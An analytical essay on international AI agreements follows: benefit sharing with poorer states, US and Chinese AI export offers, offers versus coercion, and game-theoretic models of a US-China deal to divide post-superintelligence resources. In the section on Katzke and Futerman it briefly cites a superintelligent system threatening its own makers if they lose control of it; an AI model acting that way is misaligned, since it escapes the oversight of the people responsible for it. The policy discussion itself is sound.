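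This plan still depends on many governments. The team considers it vital to include countries with very large numbers of AI chips, and its supply controls rely on close allies of the United States, which make much of the equipment. It would try to attract these countries with trade and AI technology before resorting to sanctions. Poorer members could use the coalition's computing clusters for socially beneficial purposes. So the team does favour rewarding cooperation, but with supervised access to AI rather than a share of the profits.

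The plan also leaves very little room for failure, because the team believes that one superintelligence built anywhere could kill everyone. The team cites the sanctions on North Korea as an example of how countries can respond to a state that defies a treaty, but North Korea acquired nuclear weapons anyway. An AI agreement with the same result would have failed by the team's own standard. A share might win over an undecided government, but one as determined as North Korea's would probably turn it down.

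In Forethought's note, MacAskill argues that countries outside the AI project should benefit from it, especially those that could steal its models or race by cutting corners on safety. The case for paying states not to race is fairly good. Dennis and colleagues think a lagging state might do better by investing less in AI itself and relying on the shared benefits, if it trusts the promise to share them.

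A share gives less protection against theft and espionage. It is often hard to prove who carried out a cyberattack, and a country that steals a model without being identified keeps its dividend. MacAskill also hopes that shares will discourage brinkmanship, but money does little to restrain a government that fears domination. If such a government thought a rival's AI would soon leave it defenceless, it might threaten to bomb the rival's data centres however large its dividend.

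MacAskill's remaining reason is that sharing is fairer and would improve people's lives. This applies to Ethiopia at least as much as to Malaysia, because it doesn't depend on how a country could affect the project. It is a good reason to give money away, but someone who accepts it should pay Ethiopia even if the payment doesn't change what Ethiopia does.

If the sponsors pay countries according to the trouble they could cause, they reward countries for becoming more troublesome. MacAskill mentions that democracies could buy as many chips as possible and say they would use them only in an international project. If this earned them a better deal, other countries would do the same. Using the same fixed formula for every country avoids the problem, but a formula based on population, for example, might offer the Netherlands far less than it could get by not joining. It would probably be best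 for the sponsors to pay all members by formula and negotiate separately with the few countries that supply chips or could host forbidden projects.

### What states can get without signing

The leading powers now compete to supply AI to other countries, which improves the outside option of any state that can play them off against each other. Tech Policy Press compares benefit sharing to foreign aid as a form of soft-power rivalry. Benefit sharing could matter more than aid because middle powers are less able to supply AI than aid, which leaves recipients with fewer alternatives to the United States and China.

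The American effort is the SI Exports Program. (The US government now says "Super Intelligence", or SI, instead of "artificial intelligence".) *US AI Export Program Sees 78 Applications in China Tech Race* (2026) reports that the programme had received 78 applications by July 2026, three times as many as officials had expected. In November the Department of Commerce selected a first group of 33 consortia. According to *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* (Stan, 2026), each offers a complete package of hardware, data services, models, security and applications. American diplomats present the packages to foreign governments as a menu, and the selected packages get faster export reviews and priority referrals for federal financing. From 30 November, companies could also apply for single deals without offering a complete package.

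Deals under the American AI exports programme are sales, so the buyer gains only what the technology is worth above its price. *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program* (Winter-Levy and Tawil, 2026) argues that the administration should use the programme as economic statecraft rather than just approve deals that industry would pursue anyway. If a country could have bought the same chips without the programme, American approval gives it no reason to offer anything in return.

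Qatar's deal is closer to an exchange of access for cooperation. The United States will authorise exports of up to 300,000 advanced chips through 2028, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026). Up to 100,000 are for Qatar's national AI company, and up to 200,000 are for American companies' data centres in Qatar. In return, the recipients must control physical and remote access to the chips and check who their customers are, while American officials monitor compliance. Qatar accepted these conditions without any share of American AI profits, and the chips will cost tens of billions of dollars. Permission to buy can be enough for a rich country that wants to build data centres, but not for a country like Ethiopia, which could not afford the chips.

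China makes its own offers. In July 2026 it founded the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization in Shanghai with 28 other countries. Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) says the organization aims to make AI beneficial, safe and fair for all humanity. According to China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026), Xi Jinping promised developing countries 5,000 places for AI training over five years. If divided evenly among more than a hundred developing countries, that would be fewer than ten places a year for each. Xi also promised centres for applying AI, run with regional groups such as the African Union, and a weather warning system for 30 countries. None of these pledges includes a share of Chinese AI profits.

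A consultant interviewed in *China's Xi calls for more global efforts to guide AI* (Ng and Chan, 2026) sees the organisation as China's answer to Pax Silica, an American-led framework for cooperation on AI supply chains whose signatories include Japan, the United Kingdom and India. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China, writing in DigiChina's *Forum*, thinks China is betting on countries that cannot afford the best American models and dislike following rules made by others. China's earlier attempts to found technology organisations have not been very successful, and Schaefer wants to see a broader range of members before concluding that this one is different. But Indonesia and Brazil are founding members, and both are on the new American licence list. If either refused an American-led agreement, it could turn to China's organisation instead.

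China's most valuable offer may be its open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Ng and Chan write that users, especially in developing countries, see them as an appealing and often cheaper alternative to American models, most of which nobody can download. Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group writes in DigiChina's forum that Chinese models are also approaching the frontier. The closer they come, the less a country gains from a promise of access to the latest American models. Using a slightly weaker model would make little difference to a tax office, but it could matter a great deal to an agency defending a country's power grid against hackers who had the newest model.

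A country that downloads a model still needs chips to run it. Ng and Chan report that Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in July, has 2.8 trillion parameters, the numbers that make up a model. Even at half a byte each, they would take up 1.4 terabytes of memory, more than the 1.28 terabytes on sixteen H100 chips. A country could smuggle in enough chips to run one copy, but it would need many more to serve its hospitals and businesses. An agreement that controls chips can therefore make open models much less useful to outsiders without recalling any of them.

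The supply of new open models may also shrink. DigiChina's contributors mention possible Chinese restrictions, and Schaefer adds that companies have more reason to keep their models closed as training costs rise and stronger models become riskier to release. Xi has nevertheless reaffirmed China's commitment to open models, which could make other countries dependent on Chinese technology.

An offer of money is harder for a competitor to match than an offer of access. China's leading AI firms earn about a tenth as much as OpenAI and Anthropic, so China would have to offer roughly ten times the percentage of their revenue to match an American share. If the United States and China sponsored an agreement together, neither would be available as an alternative supplier. Most countries would then have such poor alternatives that they might sign for a small share, or for none.

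### Offers and threats

Sponsors can satisfy the participation condition by making membership better or by making refusal worse. MacAskill's project would cut countries out of AI-related trade if they lost their good standing. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, an earlier draft that If Anyone Builds It published to accompany a book on superintelligence, would let only members own AI chips that could lead to superintelligence if unsupervised. Cutting a state's outside option by $1 billion has the same effect on the inequality as adding $1 billion to the payment it expects, but leaves the state much worse off. If the sponsors could cut the $4 billion outside option in the earlier example to $1 billion, the government would sign for a share worth $1.5 billion and end up $2.5 billion a year poorer than if nobody had proposed an agreement.

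Robert Nozick's essay *Coercion* (1969) gives a test for telling offers from threats. A proposal is an offer if carrying it out would leave the recipient better off than in the normal and expected course of events, and a threat if it would leave them worse off. This baseline can mean what would probably happen or what morality requires, and the two can differ. Nozick imagined a slave owner who beats a slave every day and proposes to skip tomorrow's beating in return for a favour. The proposal is an offer compared with what usually happens, but a threat compared with how the owner ought to behave. Alan Wertheimer used the moral baseline in the book *Coercion* (1987). On Wertheimer's account, a proposal is coercive if it leaves the recipient no reasonable alternative and the proposer has no right to make it.

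A state that can set the baseline can make almost any threat look like an offer. Suppose the United States offered to drop its new licence requirement if Malaysia joined an AI agreement. This would be an offer compared with December 2026, but a threat compared with October, before the requirement existed. The rule's stated purpose is to stop chips and computing power from reaching certain foreign companies, not to extract a treaty. But Dennis and colleagues warn that leading states could restrict technology that would otherwise have spread through trade, then ease the restrictions in exchange for an agreement that protects their lead.

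On the moral baseline, the answer depends on what the sponsors withhold. No country has a general right to buy another's chips, and refusing to supply a project that might kill everyone is easy to defend. The If Anyone Builds It draft justifies its restrictions this way, as protection for "all life on Earth". This reasoning does not justify the full ban on AI-related trade in MacAskill's project, which would also block harmless goods, such as drugs that a Brazilian company had designed with AI. The project's promise not to use AI to violate a country's sovereignty is even harder to defend as a reward for good standing. States already owe each other respect for their sovereignty under the United Nations Charter, so making it conditional resembles the slave owner's proposal.

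A state that comes to depend on a benefit can be threatened with its loss. Dennis and colleagues describe a country that relies on foreign AI systems for its growth and public services, and a supplier that then threatens to cut it off unless it adopts certain policies. Cash payments could create the same dependence. If a dividend paid for Kenya's schools for ten years, Kenya would expect it to continue, and a threat to stop it could force the government to accept conditions it would have rejected at the start.

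International law does little to protect weaker states from being pressured into a treaty. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty is void if a state signed it because of an unlawful threat or use of force, but this rule does not extend to economic pressure. A country that joined to avoid losing its chip supply would therefore be legally bound. It would also have a strong motive to cheat or leave as soon as it found another supplier, whereas a country that joined for a share would have to give up the share if it did so.

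## Dividing the future between rivals before either has won

Unlike other countries, the United States and China could each refuse an agreement and try to win the race. In Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026), Moorhouse argues that they might both do better to agree now on how to divide future resources, while neither knows who would win. A homeowner and an insurer can likewise both gain from a policy while the house is standing, but once lightning has struck it, the insurer has no reason to sell one. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) similarly argues that a guaranteed 20% of the power and resources that exist after superintelligence is worth more than a 20% chance of having all of them.

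### A guaranteed half against a chance of everything

In Moorhouse's example, each country controls 10 units of resources today. If they make no deal, one of them will gain a decisive strategic advantage and end up with 10,000 units, and the other will fall to 1 unit. Each has an even chance of winning. If they make a deal, each gets 5,000.

Moorhouse assumes that each tenfold increase in resources is worth the same to a state, so that going from 1,000 units to 10,000 is no better than going from 1 to 10. On a base-10 logarithmic scale, 10,000 units have a value of 4 and 1 unit has a value of 0. An even gamble between them therefore has an average value of 2, the same as a guaranteed 100 units. A state with these preferences would swap the gamble for anything above 100 units, and it would get fifty times that from the equal split.

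The same method works for any odds. Let *p* now be the American chance of winning. The gamble has an average value of 4*p* to the United States, the same as a guaranteed 10<sup>4*p*</sup> units, or 10,000<sup>*p*</sup>. China's chance is 1 − *p*, so its gamble is worth 10,000<sup>1−*p*</sup> units. These are the smallest amounts the two governments would accept, and the rest of the 10,000 units is the surplus, or the gain from making a deal.

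| American chance of winning | Least the United States would accept | Least China would accept | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 100 | 100 | 9,800 |
| 0.90 | 3,981 | 2.5 | 6,016 |
| 0.95 | 6,310 | 1.6 | 3,689 |
| 0.99 | 9,120 | 1.1 | 879 |

At *p* = 0.9, both countries would accept any division that gave the United States between 39.8% and 99.97%. This range includes an equal split, so the United States would settle for half even if it were 90% sure of winning. It would refuse half if 4*p* exceeded 3.70, the logarithm of 5,000, which happens at about *p* = 0.92. China would likewise refuse half if its own chance of winning were above about 0.92, so both countries would accept an equal split when *p* is between about 0.08 and 0.92.

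A large surplus also lets the two powers give other countries a share. If they first set aside 10% for everyone else, the proportion in MacAskill's Intelsat plan, each could still have 4,500 units at even odds. At *p* = 0.99, the same reserve would make a deal impossible, because the two powers would demand a total of 9,121 units and only 9,000 would be left.

### How much risk a state would pay to avoid

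These results depend heavily on the assumption that the two powers value resources logarithmically. Moorhouse uses a gentler curve, the square root, in a smaller example where two parties face even odds of holding 100 units or 25. With that curve, the two powers would each need a larger guaranteed share to accept a deal. If they valued resources linearly, so that 10,000 units were exactly twice as good as 5,000, the gain from a deal would disappear.

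| How a state values resources | Value of the gamble at even odds | Odds at which both accept an equal split | Least the United States accepts at *p* = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithm | 100 | about 0.08 to 0.92 | 3,981 |
| Square root | 2,550 | about 0.30 to 0.70 | 8,118 |
| Linear | 5,000 | only 0.50, with no gain | 9,000 |

Linear states, which value each extra dollar equally, would insist on shares that matched their odds of winning. They would then need some other reason to sign, such as avoiding the cost of the contest. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, a standard work on why states fight, Fearon (1995) imagines two states dividing $100. Either can start a war that costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of taking everything. War is then worth $30 to each side, so both prefer any peaceful split in which each gets more than $30.

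An AI race could destroy value in the same way. If it had a 10% chance of leaving both countries with nothing, two linear states with otherwise even odds of winning would each value the race at about 4,500 units. Both would accept any division in the narrow range between 45% and 55%, even though neither is averse to risk.

How much a real government would value half the future depends on what it wants. One that mainly wants security might find half almost as good as everything, since half is enough to deter an attack, while one that wants to spread its ideology as widely as possible might value all of it twice as much as half. Fearon thinks most leaders would rather have half of what is at stake than an even chance at all or nothing, because they want to keep their territory and power. He likens a leader who would take the gamble to a compulsive gambler and suggests Hitler as a possible example.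 This is reasonable evidence that leaders dislike risk, but it does not show that they dislike it as much as a logarithmic utility function implies.

### Rivals who disagree about the odds

Moorhouse assumes that both governments agree on *p*. If each thinks it will probably win, together they may demand more than there is to divide. In Fearon's example, two states are each certain of victory and value war at $80, so no division of $100 can satisfy both.

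The more averse to risk states are, the more optimistic both can be about winning and still reach a deal. If the United States and China each put their own chance at 80% and had logarithmic utility, each would demand only 1,585 units, and they could easily agree. They could still agree at 90% each, but at 95% each they would demand 12,619 units in total, and no deal would be possible. With square-root utility they could not agree even at 80% each, and with linear utility they could not agree if their estimates added up to more than 100%.

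Fearon argues that rational states with the same information should reach the same estimate of each side's chances, so disagreement between them must come from information that one side has and the other lacks. They can't settle it by telling each other what they know, because a state gains in bargaining by appearing stronger than it is. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* applies this argument to AI, noting that satellites can reveal the capacity of a rival's data centres but not which algorithms are running in them. The problem grows as companies keep their best models internal for longer. A country could prove its lead by opening its laboratories to the other side, but it might lose the lead by doing so.

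Even accurate estimates do not help a country that everyone expects to lose. At *p* = 0.99, China would accept 1.1 units, about a tenth of what it has today, and the United States would demand at least 91% of the total. If an American victory were certain, the United States would gain nothing by sharing.

### Why waiting is expensive

Moorhouse argues that the surplus can be expected to shrink whatever the current odds. A rational government's best estimate of tomorrow's odds is today's odds, because if it expected them to rise or fall, it would already have changed its estimate. But news will move them one way or the other. Suppose *p* is 0.5 today and will be either 0.9 or 0.1 next year. The average is still 0.5, but the surplus falls from 9,800 units to 6,016 in either case.

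The result also holds if one country is already ahead. Suppose America's chance of winning is 80% today and next year will be either 95% or 65%, with equal odds. The surplus is 8,409 units now. Next year it will be 3,689 if America's chance rises and 9,577 if it falls, an average of 6,633. The average is lower than today's surplus because the surplus would fall more if China's position worsened than it would rise if China's position improved.

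It might seem that the laggard should wait and hope to catch up, but in Moorhouse's model the leader has more reason to hold out. Say the two countries would divide the surplus equally whenever they signed:

- If they sign now, the United States gets 5,789 units and China gets 4,211.
- If they sign next year, the United States gets 8,154 or 5,187, a gamble that it values at 6,503 units.
- China gets 1,846 or 4,813 next year, a gamble that it values at 2,981 units.

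The United States therefore prefers to wait. But China could offer it 6,800 units to sign now and keep 3,200, which would leave both better off than waiting. Delay makes the terms uncertain for both countries, though it destroys no resources in this example. The laggard can secure certain terms by accepting a smaller share.

Early terms might also be fairer. The economist John Harsanyi showed in 1955 that people who maximise their expected benefit, without knowing which position in society they will occupy, would choose the arrangements that give the greatest total welfare. Moorhouse thinks a deal made under shared uncertainty would resemble that choice, while a later one would mostly reflect bargaining power. The comparison is imperfect because the two countries already know a lot about their positions, including the American lead in compute.

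### Which side would have to pay

Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, model the same choice but include the risk of catastrophe. The guarantees would come from proposed security processors, attached to AI chips, that could prove what the chips had been used for. Aarne and Petrie ask whether two powers would keep an agreement that relied on these processors, and then whether the powers would join it in the first place.

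They set the value of mutual cooperation at 1 and the value of both defeat and catastrophe at 0. *U* is the value of winning the race, *d* is the probability that a race ends in catastrophe, and *w* is a state's chance of winning if it breaks the agreement first. The state keeps the agreement if

*U* × (1 − *d*) × *w* < 1

With *U* = 1.5 and *d* = 0.1, cooperation holds as long as *w* is below 0.74. Aarne and Petrie think quick detection would probably keep it below that, since a rival who learned of the breach early could start racing almost at once. If *d* is greater than 1 − 1/*U*, a third in this case, breaking the agreement does not pay at any odds. (They print this threshold as 1/*U*, which does not follow from their inequality.)

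The choice of 1.5 is a compromise. Aarne and Petrie estimate that *U* would be between 2 and 10 for states that valued territory and resources linearly, and close to 1 for states that cared little about gaining more than they have. With the logarithm, winning is worth 4 and Moorhouse's equal split is worth 3.70, so *U* is 1.08. It is about 1.4 with the square root and 2 with linear values. If *U* is 1.08, a 10% risk of catastrophe would make even a country that was otherwise sure to win accept half. If *U* is 2, a country facing the same risk would refuse if it otherwise had a better than 56% chance of winning.

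The same inequality applies to the decision to join, but the leader starts with better odds. At an 80% chance of winning, the race is worth 1.5 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 1.08 to the leader, slightly more than cooperation. Aarne and Petrie suggest that the laggard could then offer concessions to make the agreement more valuable to the leader. In this example, the concessions would have to be worth at least 0.08 to the leader. The laggard has a 20% chance of winning and values the race at 0.27, so it could give up a lot and still gain by joining. The leader would join without any concessions if it put the risk of catastrophe above about 17%.

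Aarne and Petrie acknowledge a weakness in their model, which counts defeat by a rival as just as bad as extinction. Most governments would probably rather be conquered than see everyone die. Such a government would fear a race less than the model implies, so it would be somewhat more willing to break an agreement or stay out of one.

Payment can also go from the leader to the laggard. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) includes a scenario in which an American company builds an AI system that can do almost all remote work, and the United States has about 80% of the world's AI chips. China threatens war unless American development slows down. The two governments agree to let China verify the slowdown, and China might also receive the previous generation of models or a direct economic benefit from American growth. China gets these terms because it can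 threaten damage, whereas a losing country in Moorhouse's model has no such power and must accept any deal slightly better than losing.

Friedman thinks the bargaining over Plan A would fail on this point. Access to American algorithms and time for Chinese firms to catch up would make the plan attractive to Beijing, but these are the terms Washington is least likely to accept. If a deal preserved a decisive American lead, Beijing would see it as containment. Money might be easier to concede, but Moorhouse's equal split covers resources in general, including those that produce military power. Washington might object to that as strongly as to sharing algorithms.

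### Restraint without payment

If racing is bad enough for both countries, neither has to be paid to stop. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, begin with the assumptions that usually justify an American race: superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, and governments know this and put their survival first. They argue that the same assumptions make the race self-defeating:

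- A rival that expected to lose its nuclear deterrent would have reason to attack the leader's data centres before the project was finished.
- A system that could defeat a superpower's armed forces would also threaten its own makers if they lost control of it.
- The few people in charge of such a system could overthrow their own country's democracy, which the race was supposed to protect.

Katzke and Futerman conclude that the two countries face a trust dilemma, in which each prefers to hold back if the other does. In a prisoner's dilemma, each does better by racing whatever the other does. They illustrate the trust dilemma with payoffs of 10 each if both hold back and 1 each if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. (Their table swaps these two figures, which contradicts their explanation.) With these payoffs, a country should hold back if it thinks there is more than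 a one-in-nine chance that its rival will too. Inspections could be quite unreliable and still provide that much confidence.

But the conclusion depends on these payoffs, which are only illustrative. If racing alone were worth 12 instead of 2, each country would race whatever it expected the other to do. A share could change that if it added more than 2 to the value of mutual restraint. Payment is therefore useful if the governments fear the race somewhat less than Katzke and Futerman think they should, but unnecessary if they already fear it that much.

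Moorhouse's example leaves out catastrophe and gives little support to a halt. Each country now has 10 units, and at even odds the race is worth 100 to each. Both would rather race than sign a treaty that kept them where they are, though both would most prefer an equal split of the winnings. An early split is thus a reason to develop AI under agreed terms, and the case for stopping has to rest on the dangers of developing it. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, likewise finds that adding shared risks such as misuse and misalignment to a model of the race could create conditions for cooperation.

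In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) assume that a race carries a 15% risk of catastrophe and vary the cost of that catastrophe. When the cost is high enough, both countries pause. When it is low, both race, and they are most tempted to do so when they are nearly level. This is awkward for Moorhouse's argument, because the two countries would also gain most from an agreement to share when their odds are nearly even, which is when cutting corners on safety is most likely to decide the race.

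In another part of Roussel and colleagues' model, a leader with a comfortable advantage pauses out of caution while the laggard races, hoping to overtake it. The model does not include payments, but such a leader would have good reason to offer one, because it wants the laggard to stop and the laggard would be giving up only a small chance of winning.

All of this matters less if the race has no outright winner. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that losing would be much less frightening if AI did not provide a decisive strategic advantage. If the loser in Moorhouse's example kept 1,000 units instead of 1, the gamble would be worth about 3,160 units at even odds, and a guaranteed 5,000 would be worth only 1.6 times as much, instead of fifty times. Some of the danger that Katzke and Futerman describe would also disappear, since nobody would need to start a war to prevent an advantage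 that was not decisive.

### Deciding too early

Many people who think about a transition to superintelligence want to postpone permanent decisions until humanity understands its situation better. A treaty that divided the future between two governments would be about as permanent as a decision can be. Moorhouse takes this to be the main objection to early deals. A government might later realise that its reasoning was poor even given what it knew when it signed, that its values had changed, or that it had relied on AI advice it did not understand. These worries go beyond bad luck, which can leave anyone who buys insurance wishing they had not.

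A poor country could sell a permanent claim on AI wealth too cheaply because it needed cash that year. Many Russians made the same mistake in the 1990s, when the government gave every citizen a voucher for a share of the national wealth. Most people were struggling with hyperinflation and knew little about shares, so they sold their vouchers almost at once for trivial sums, and a small group of insiders became extremely rich.

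However, if the two countries wait, one may gain a decisive strategic advantage and settle the division alone, perhaps after no more reflection than the two governments would have done together. Moorhouse also argues that a future with at least two powers leaves more room to compare different ways of living and to correct mistakes. These are good reasons not to wait if a winner is likely to emerge soon, but weak ones if the countries can slow down. A commenter on *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?*, a summary of Moorhouse's argument, would prefer the two powers to agree not to build superintelligence until there was broad consensus on how to do it safely. Such an agreement would postpone the division without leaving it to the winner.

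Moorhouse also suggests that an early deal could cover only resources likely to be useful within 20 years, with a commitment to negotiate again near the end of that period. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 provided for a review after 30 years, partly because its members did not know what the continent's resources would be worth, and Moorhouse thinks this may have made the treaty possible. But an expiry date weakens the insurance a deal provides. If the American chance of winning had risen to 99% by the time of the review, the United States could demand 91% of everything that remained. Both countries would know this in advance and might race to be stronger when the deal expired.

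Moorhouse proposes other safeguards, mainly for deals between individuals. These include a test of whether the parties understand what they are signing and a way to cancel a deal that was clearly unwise when they made it. An agreed AI model could serve as the judge. Two great powers are unlikely to take such a test, and each would distrust a judge that the other had helped to build. A cap on the share of future resources that anyone can commit would be easier to adapt to states. Moorhouse mentions 10% as a possible figure.

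Capping the shared portion would keep much of the benefit. Suppose the two countries agreed to share only 10% of the 10,000 units equally and left the other 90% to the winner. The winner would get 9,500 units and the loser about 500. With logarithmic utility and even odds, that gamble is worth about 2,180 guaranteed units to each country, compared with 100 without a deal. Sharing only 1% would still raise the value to about 700. Most of the benefit comes from ensuring that the loser does not end up with almost nothing, so the two powers could protect each other against the worst outcome while still leaving most of the units to the winner.

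A limited agreement may also be easier to negotiate. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), an American think tank, considers a grand bargain to end the broader AI competition between the two countries "neither realistic nor desirable", and recommends narrow talks about extreme risks. Guaranteeing the loser a small share would go further than such talks, but would require much less of either government than an equal division of everything. It would still depend on the winner paying after it had become strong enough to refuse.

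## Why a promise of future payment may not be believed

Suppose the United States promises other countries a share of its wealth from AI and then wins the race to develop it. By the time the payments are due, those countries will have lost most of their power to collect them, and they can foresee this before they sign. This is a commitment problem, in which others doubt a promise because the promiser will later gain by breaking it and nobody can enforce it. The president who signs may intend to pay but cannot bind every successor, and no court can force a superpower to keep a treaty.

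### How instalments and lump sums fail

Imagine that China agrees to stay out of the race and the United States agrees to pay it at the end of each year. After three years of this, China will be too far behind to catch up. Both governments can reason backwards from that point:

1. At the end of the third year, China can no longer threaten to race, so the United States keeps the money.
2. China expects this, so it starts racing at the beginning of the third year, while it still has a chance.
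3. The United States expects that too. It keeps the money at the end of the second year, because paying would not hold China back.
4. China therefore has no reason to wait through the second year, or, by the same reasoning, the first. It never accepts the deal.

This reasoning holds only if both governments know roughly when the threat will expire. If the American lead had only a 5% chance of becoming insurmountable each year, the payments would last about twenty years on average. China might well prefer that income to a poor chance of winning.

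Paying everything at the start also fails, because China could break the agreement by spending the money on chips and racing to develop AI. The United States could insist that China dismantle its data centres first, but then China would have to trust the United States to pay afterwards.

As Moorhouse notes in Forethought's paper on early deals, escrow cannot hold wealth that nobody has created yet. A neutral party could hold existing money and release it as China complied, but in Moorhouse's example, the United States could put all 10 of its present units into escrow and still cover only 0.2% of the 5,000 that China was due. Similarly, in most common law countries, people generally cannot sign over income they expect from a contract that does not exist yet.

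Inspections don't solve the problem either. They can reveal whether China is training a forbidden model, but the United States could openly stop paying. Friedman makes the general point that monitoring can detect a violation but cannot give a state a reason to stay in an agreement after the balance of power has changed.

Kenya is in a weaker position than China because it cannot threaten to race. The Netherlands and Taiwan are better placed, because a leader that needs new chips and chip-making machines every year has to keep its suppliers willing to sell. Their leverage would last until the leader's AI could design substitutes for their products.

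### Paying with discoveries instead of money

Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, a preliminary draft, asked whether a leader could keep a laggard out of the race by sharing technology. Their model has two states, each with a stock of AI knowledge, and one state starts ahead. In each round:

- Each state decides whether to do research, at a cost of 1.
- A state that does research may make a discovery, which adds one unit to its knowledge. It may also cause a failure, such as an accident, that harms both states equally.
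- The state with more knowledge decides how much of it to give to the other.

Every unit of knowledge produces a fixed benefit each round, which goes to the state that possesses the unit or is split equally if both do. At some level of knowledge, which neither state knows in advance, a discovery turns out to be transformative AI and the race ends. In every later round, the winner receives a prize and the loser suffers a loss.

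Without a deal, both states race, although the laggard may drop out if it falls too far behind. Under the deal, the laggard does no research. Whenever the leader makes a discovery, it gives the laggard one older unit of knowledge, so the gap between them stays the same. If either state breaks the deal, they permanently return to racing.

The constant gap makes the promise believable. If the leader shares knowledge, the laggard remains as dangerous a competitor in the fiftieth round as in the first, so the leader always has the same reason to keep sharing. If the leader paid in money instead, it would keep making discoveries while the laggard stood still, and the laggard would become less of a threat.

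Both states also gain from the arrangement. The leader is certain to reach transformative AI first, and the laggard gets useful technology without paying for research. Only one state is now trying out new designs, which halves the expected number of failures per round.

### Neither too far behind nor too close

In one of Stafford and Trager's examples, a unit of knowledge is worth 0.9 per round, the winner of the race gains 1 per round and the loser loses 4. Whether the deal holds depends on the gap:

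| Units of knowledge between them | Laggard | Leader | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prefers to race | Would share | Race |
| 2 | Accepts the deal | Shares | Deal holds |
| 3 or more | Accepts the deal | Prefers not to share | Race |

The leader gets the full 0.9 per round instead of half if it withholds a discovery, a gain of 0.45. It is tempted to withhold when the laggard has little chance of winning, but not when the laggard is close enough to win. A laggard only one unit behind has too good a chance of winning to give it up. Stafford and Trager call this the Goldilocks effect.

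The deal needs high stakes. With the loser's cost cut from 4 to 1, the deal failed at every gap. The laggard would then have accepted it even when close behind, but the leader had too little to fear from a race to share anything. High stakes do not make the race any safer. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) found in a related model that races are usually more dangerous when a small lead does more to raise the chance of victory.

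A race can also be avoided when the gap between leader and laggard is large. If ordinary advances in AI bring only small benefits, a laggard that is far enough behind gives up without being paid. If failures are costly enough, the leader will share even with a laggard that has no hope of winning, just to stop it from causing accidents. But if ordinary advances are very profitable compared with the expected harm from failures, there will be a race whatever the size of the gap. The large revenues of today's AI companies are therefore a bad sign for this kind of deal, unless governments also come to expect very costly accidents.

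Stafford and Trager also tested whether the deal needs perfect monitoring. In one version of the model, the laggard can do research in secret, but it cannot use its discoveries without revealing them, and an accident would expose the research. The laggard does better by keeping the deal if transformative AI is likely to be many rounds away, or if accidents are frequent or very damaging to it.

In another version, the laggard cannot see what the leader has discovered, so the leader must hand over one unit on a fixed schedule. A leader that has been unlucky in its research may have nothing new to give. The laggard cannot tell this from cheating, so it resumes the race. The deal can still be worth making, although there is always some chance that bad luck will end it.

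In each version, only one of the two states cannot see what the other is doing. Stafford and Trager do not conclude that a deal could survive if neither could see the other's actions, and they expect real agreements to need at least enough inspection to detect large-scale cheating.

### What money and technology each put at risk

When Stafford and Trager let the leader pay in money, they found that sometimes both money and technology worked, sometimes only money did, and sometimes only technology did. Technology has the advantage when discoveries come quickly but transformative AI is still far away. Quick discoveries let the laggard predict when the leader will be far enough ahead to stop paying, so the deal unravels as in the three-year example. If discoveries are rare, the payments last long enough to be worth having.

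Sharing money is safer than sharing technology because, as the gap between the leader and the laggard widens, a race becomes less likely even if the deal later breaks down. When technology is shared, the laggard remains able to race, which gives the leader a reason to keep its promise but also makes a breakdown dangerous. If China stayed two discoveries behind the United States for ten years and the agreement then collapsed, two countries would be close to transformative AI instead of one.

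This danger is greater in reality than in the model, which assumes that knowledge the leader hands over never causes an accident, because the leader has already tested it, and that there is no third country to steal it. In reality, the recipient could use the knowledge for weapons or let it leak. Stafford and Trager acknowledge that for the most dangerous technologies, a complete ban on research might be better for humanity than a sharing deal.

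A leader could instead let the laggard use its AI over the internet without revealing how it works. This spreads dangerous knowledge much less than handing over designs or model weights would. But the leader can switch off the service at any time, and the laggard learns little from it that would help it race. A promise of access therefore has the same weakness as a promise of money.

Sharing technology also does not give the laggard a share of the final prize. In the model, the leader keeps its last discovery to itself, the race ends, and the laggard suffers the harm of losing from then on. The laggard still benefits from the knowledge it received during the race, but it has no claim on the wealth that transformative AI later produces. A government that wants a share of that wealth needs a guarantee that will still hold after the leader has won.

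### Guarantees against a leader that has already won

States usually keep their treaties partly to avoid sanctions and damage to their reputation. Moorhouse argues that these threats would not matter to a state that could gain a decisive strategic advantage by breaking a treaty. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, adds that reputation would still matter if countries with advanced AI continued to gain from trading with countries without it, which is uncertain. A leading state that needed foreign minerals or markets might therefore keep paying.

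*Equity held from the start* avoids part of the escrow problem. A national fund can own 1% of an AI company today, before the company has earned the profits, so nobody has to hand over the stake after the race. If the company stopped paying dividends to foreigners, the fund could sue. But a court ruling protects the fund only if the government obeys it, and a government with a decisive advantage could seize the stock without fearing retaliation. The fund's best remaining protection would be the domestic shareholders on whom Bostrom's plan also relies.

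*Data centres on other members' territory* give the hosts something to seize if the leader doesn't pay. Suppose that 30% of the leader's computing power is abroad, that its AI income is proportional to its computing power, and that it owes the hosts 5% of that income. If it refused to pay and the hosts seized the centres, it would lose 30% of its AI income to save 5%. The threat works only while the hosts can carry it out and the leader still needs the centres. A leader with a decisive advantage could defend them by force, or might already have built enough capacity at home to do without them.

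Placing the centres within a rival's reach could also provoke the conflict it is supposed to prevent. Friedman warns that fear of losing the chance to strike might lead either side to attack first, or to destroy valuable equipment because of a false alarm. Nuclear deterrence is more stable because submarines and buried missiles can survive a first strike.

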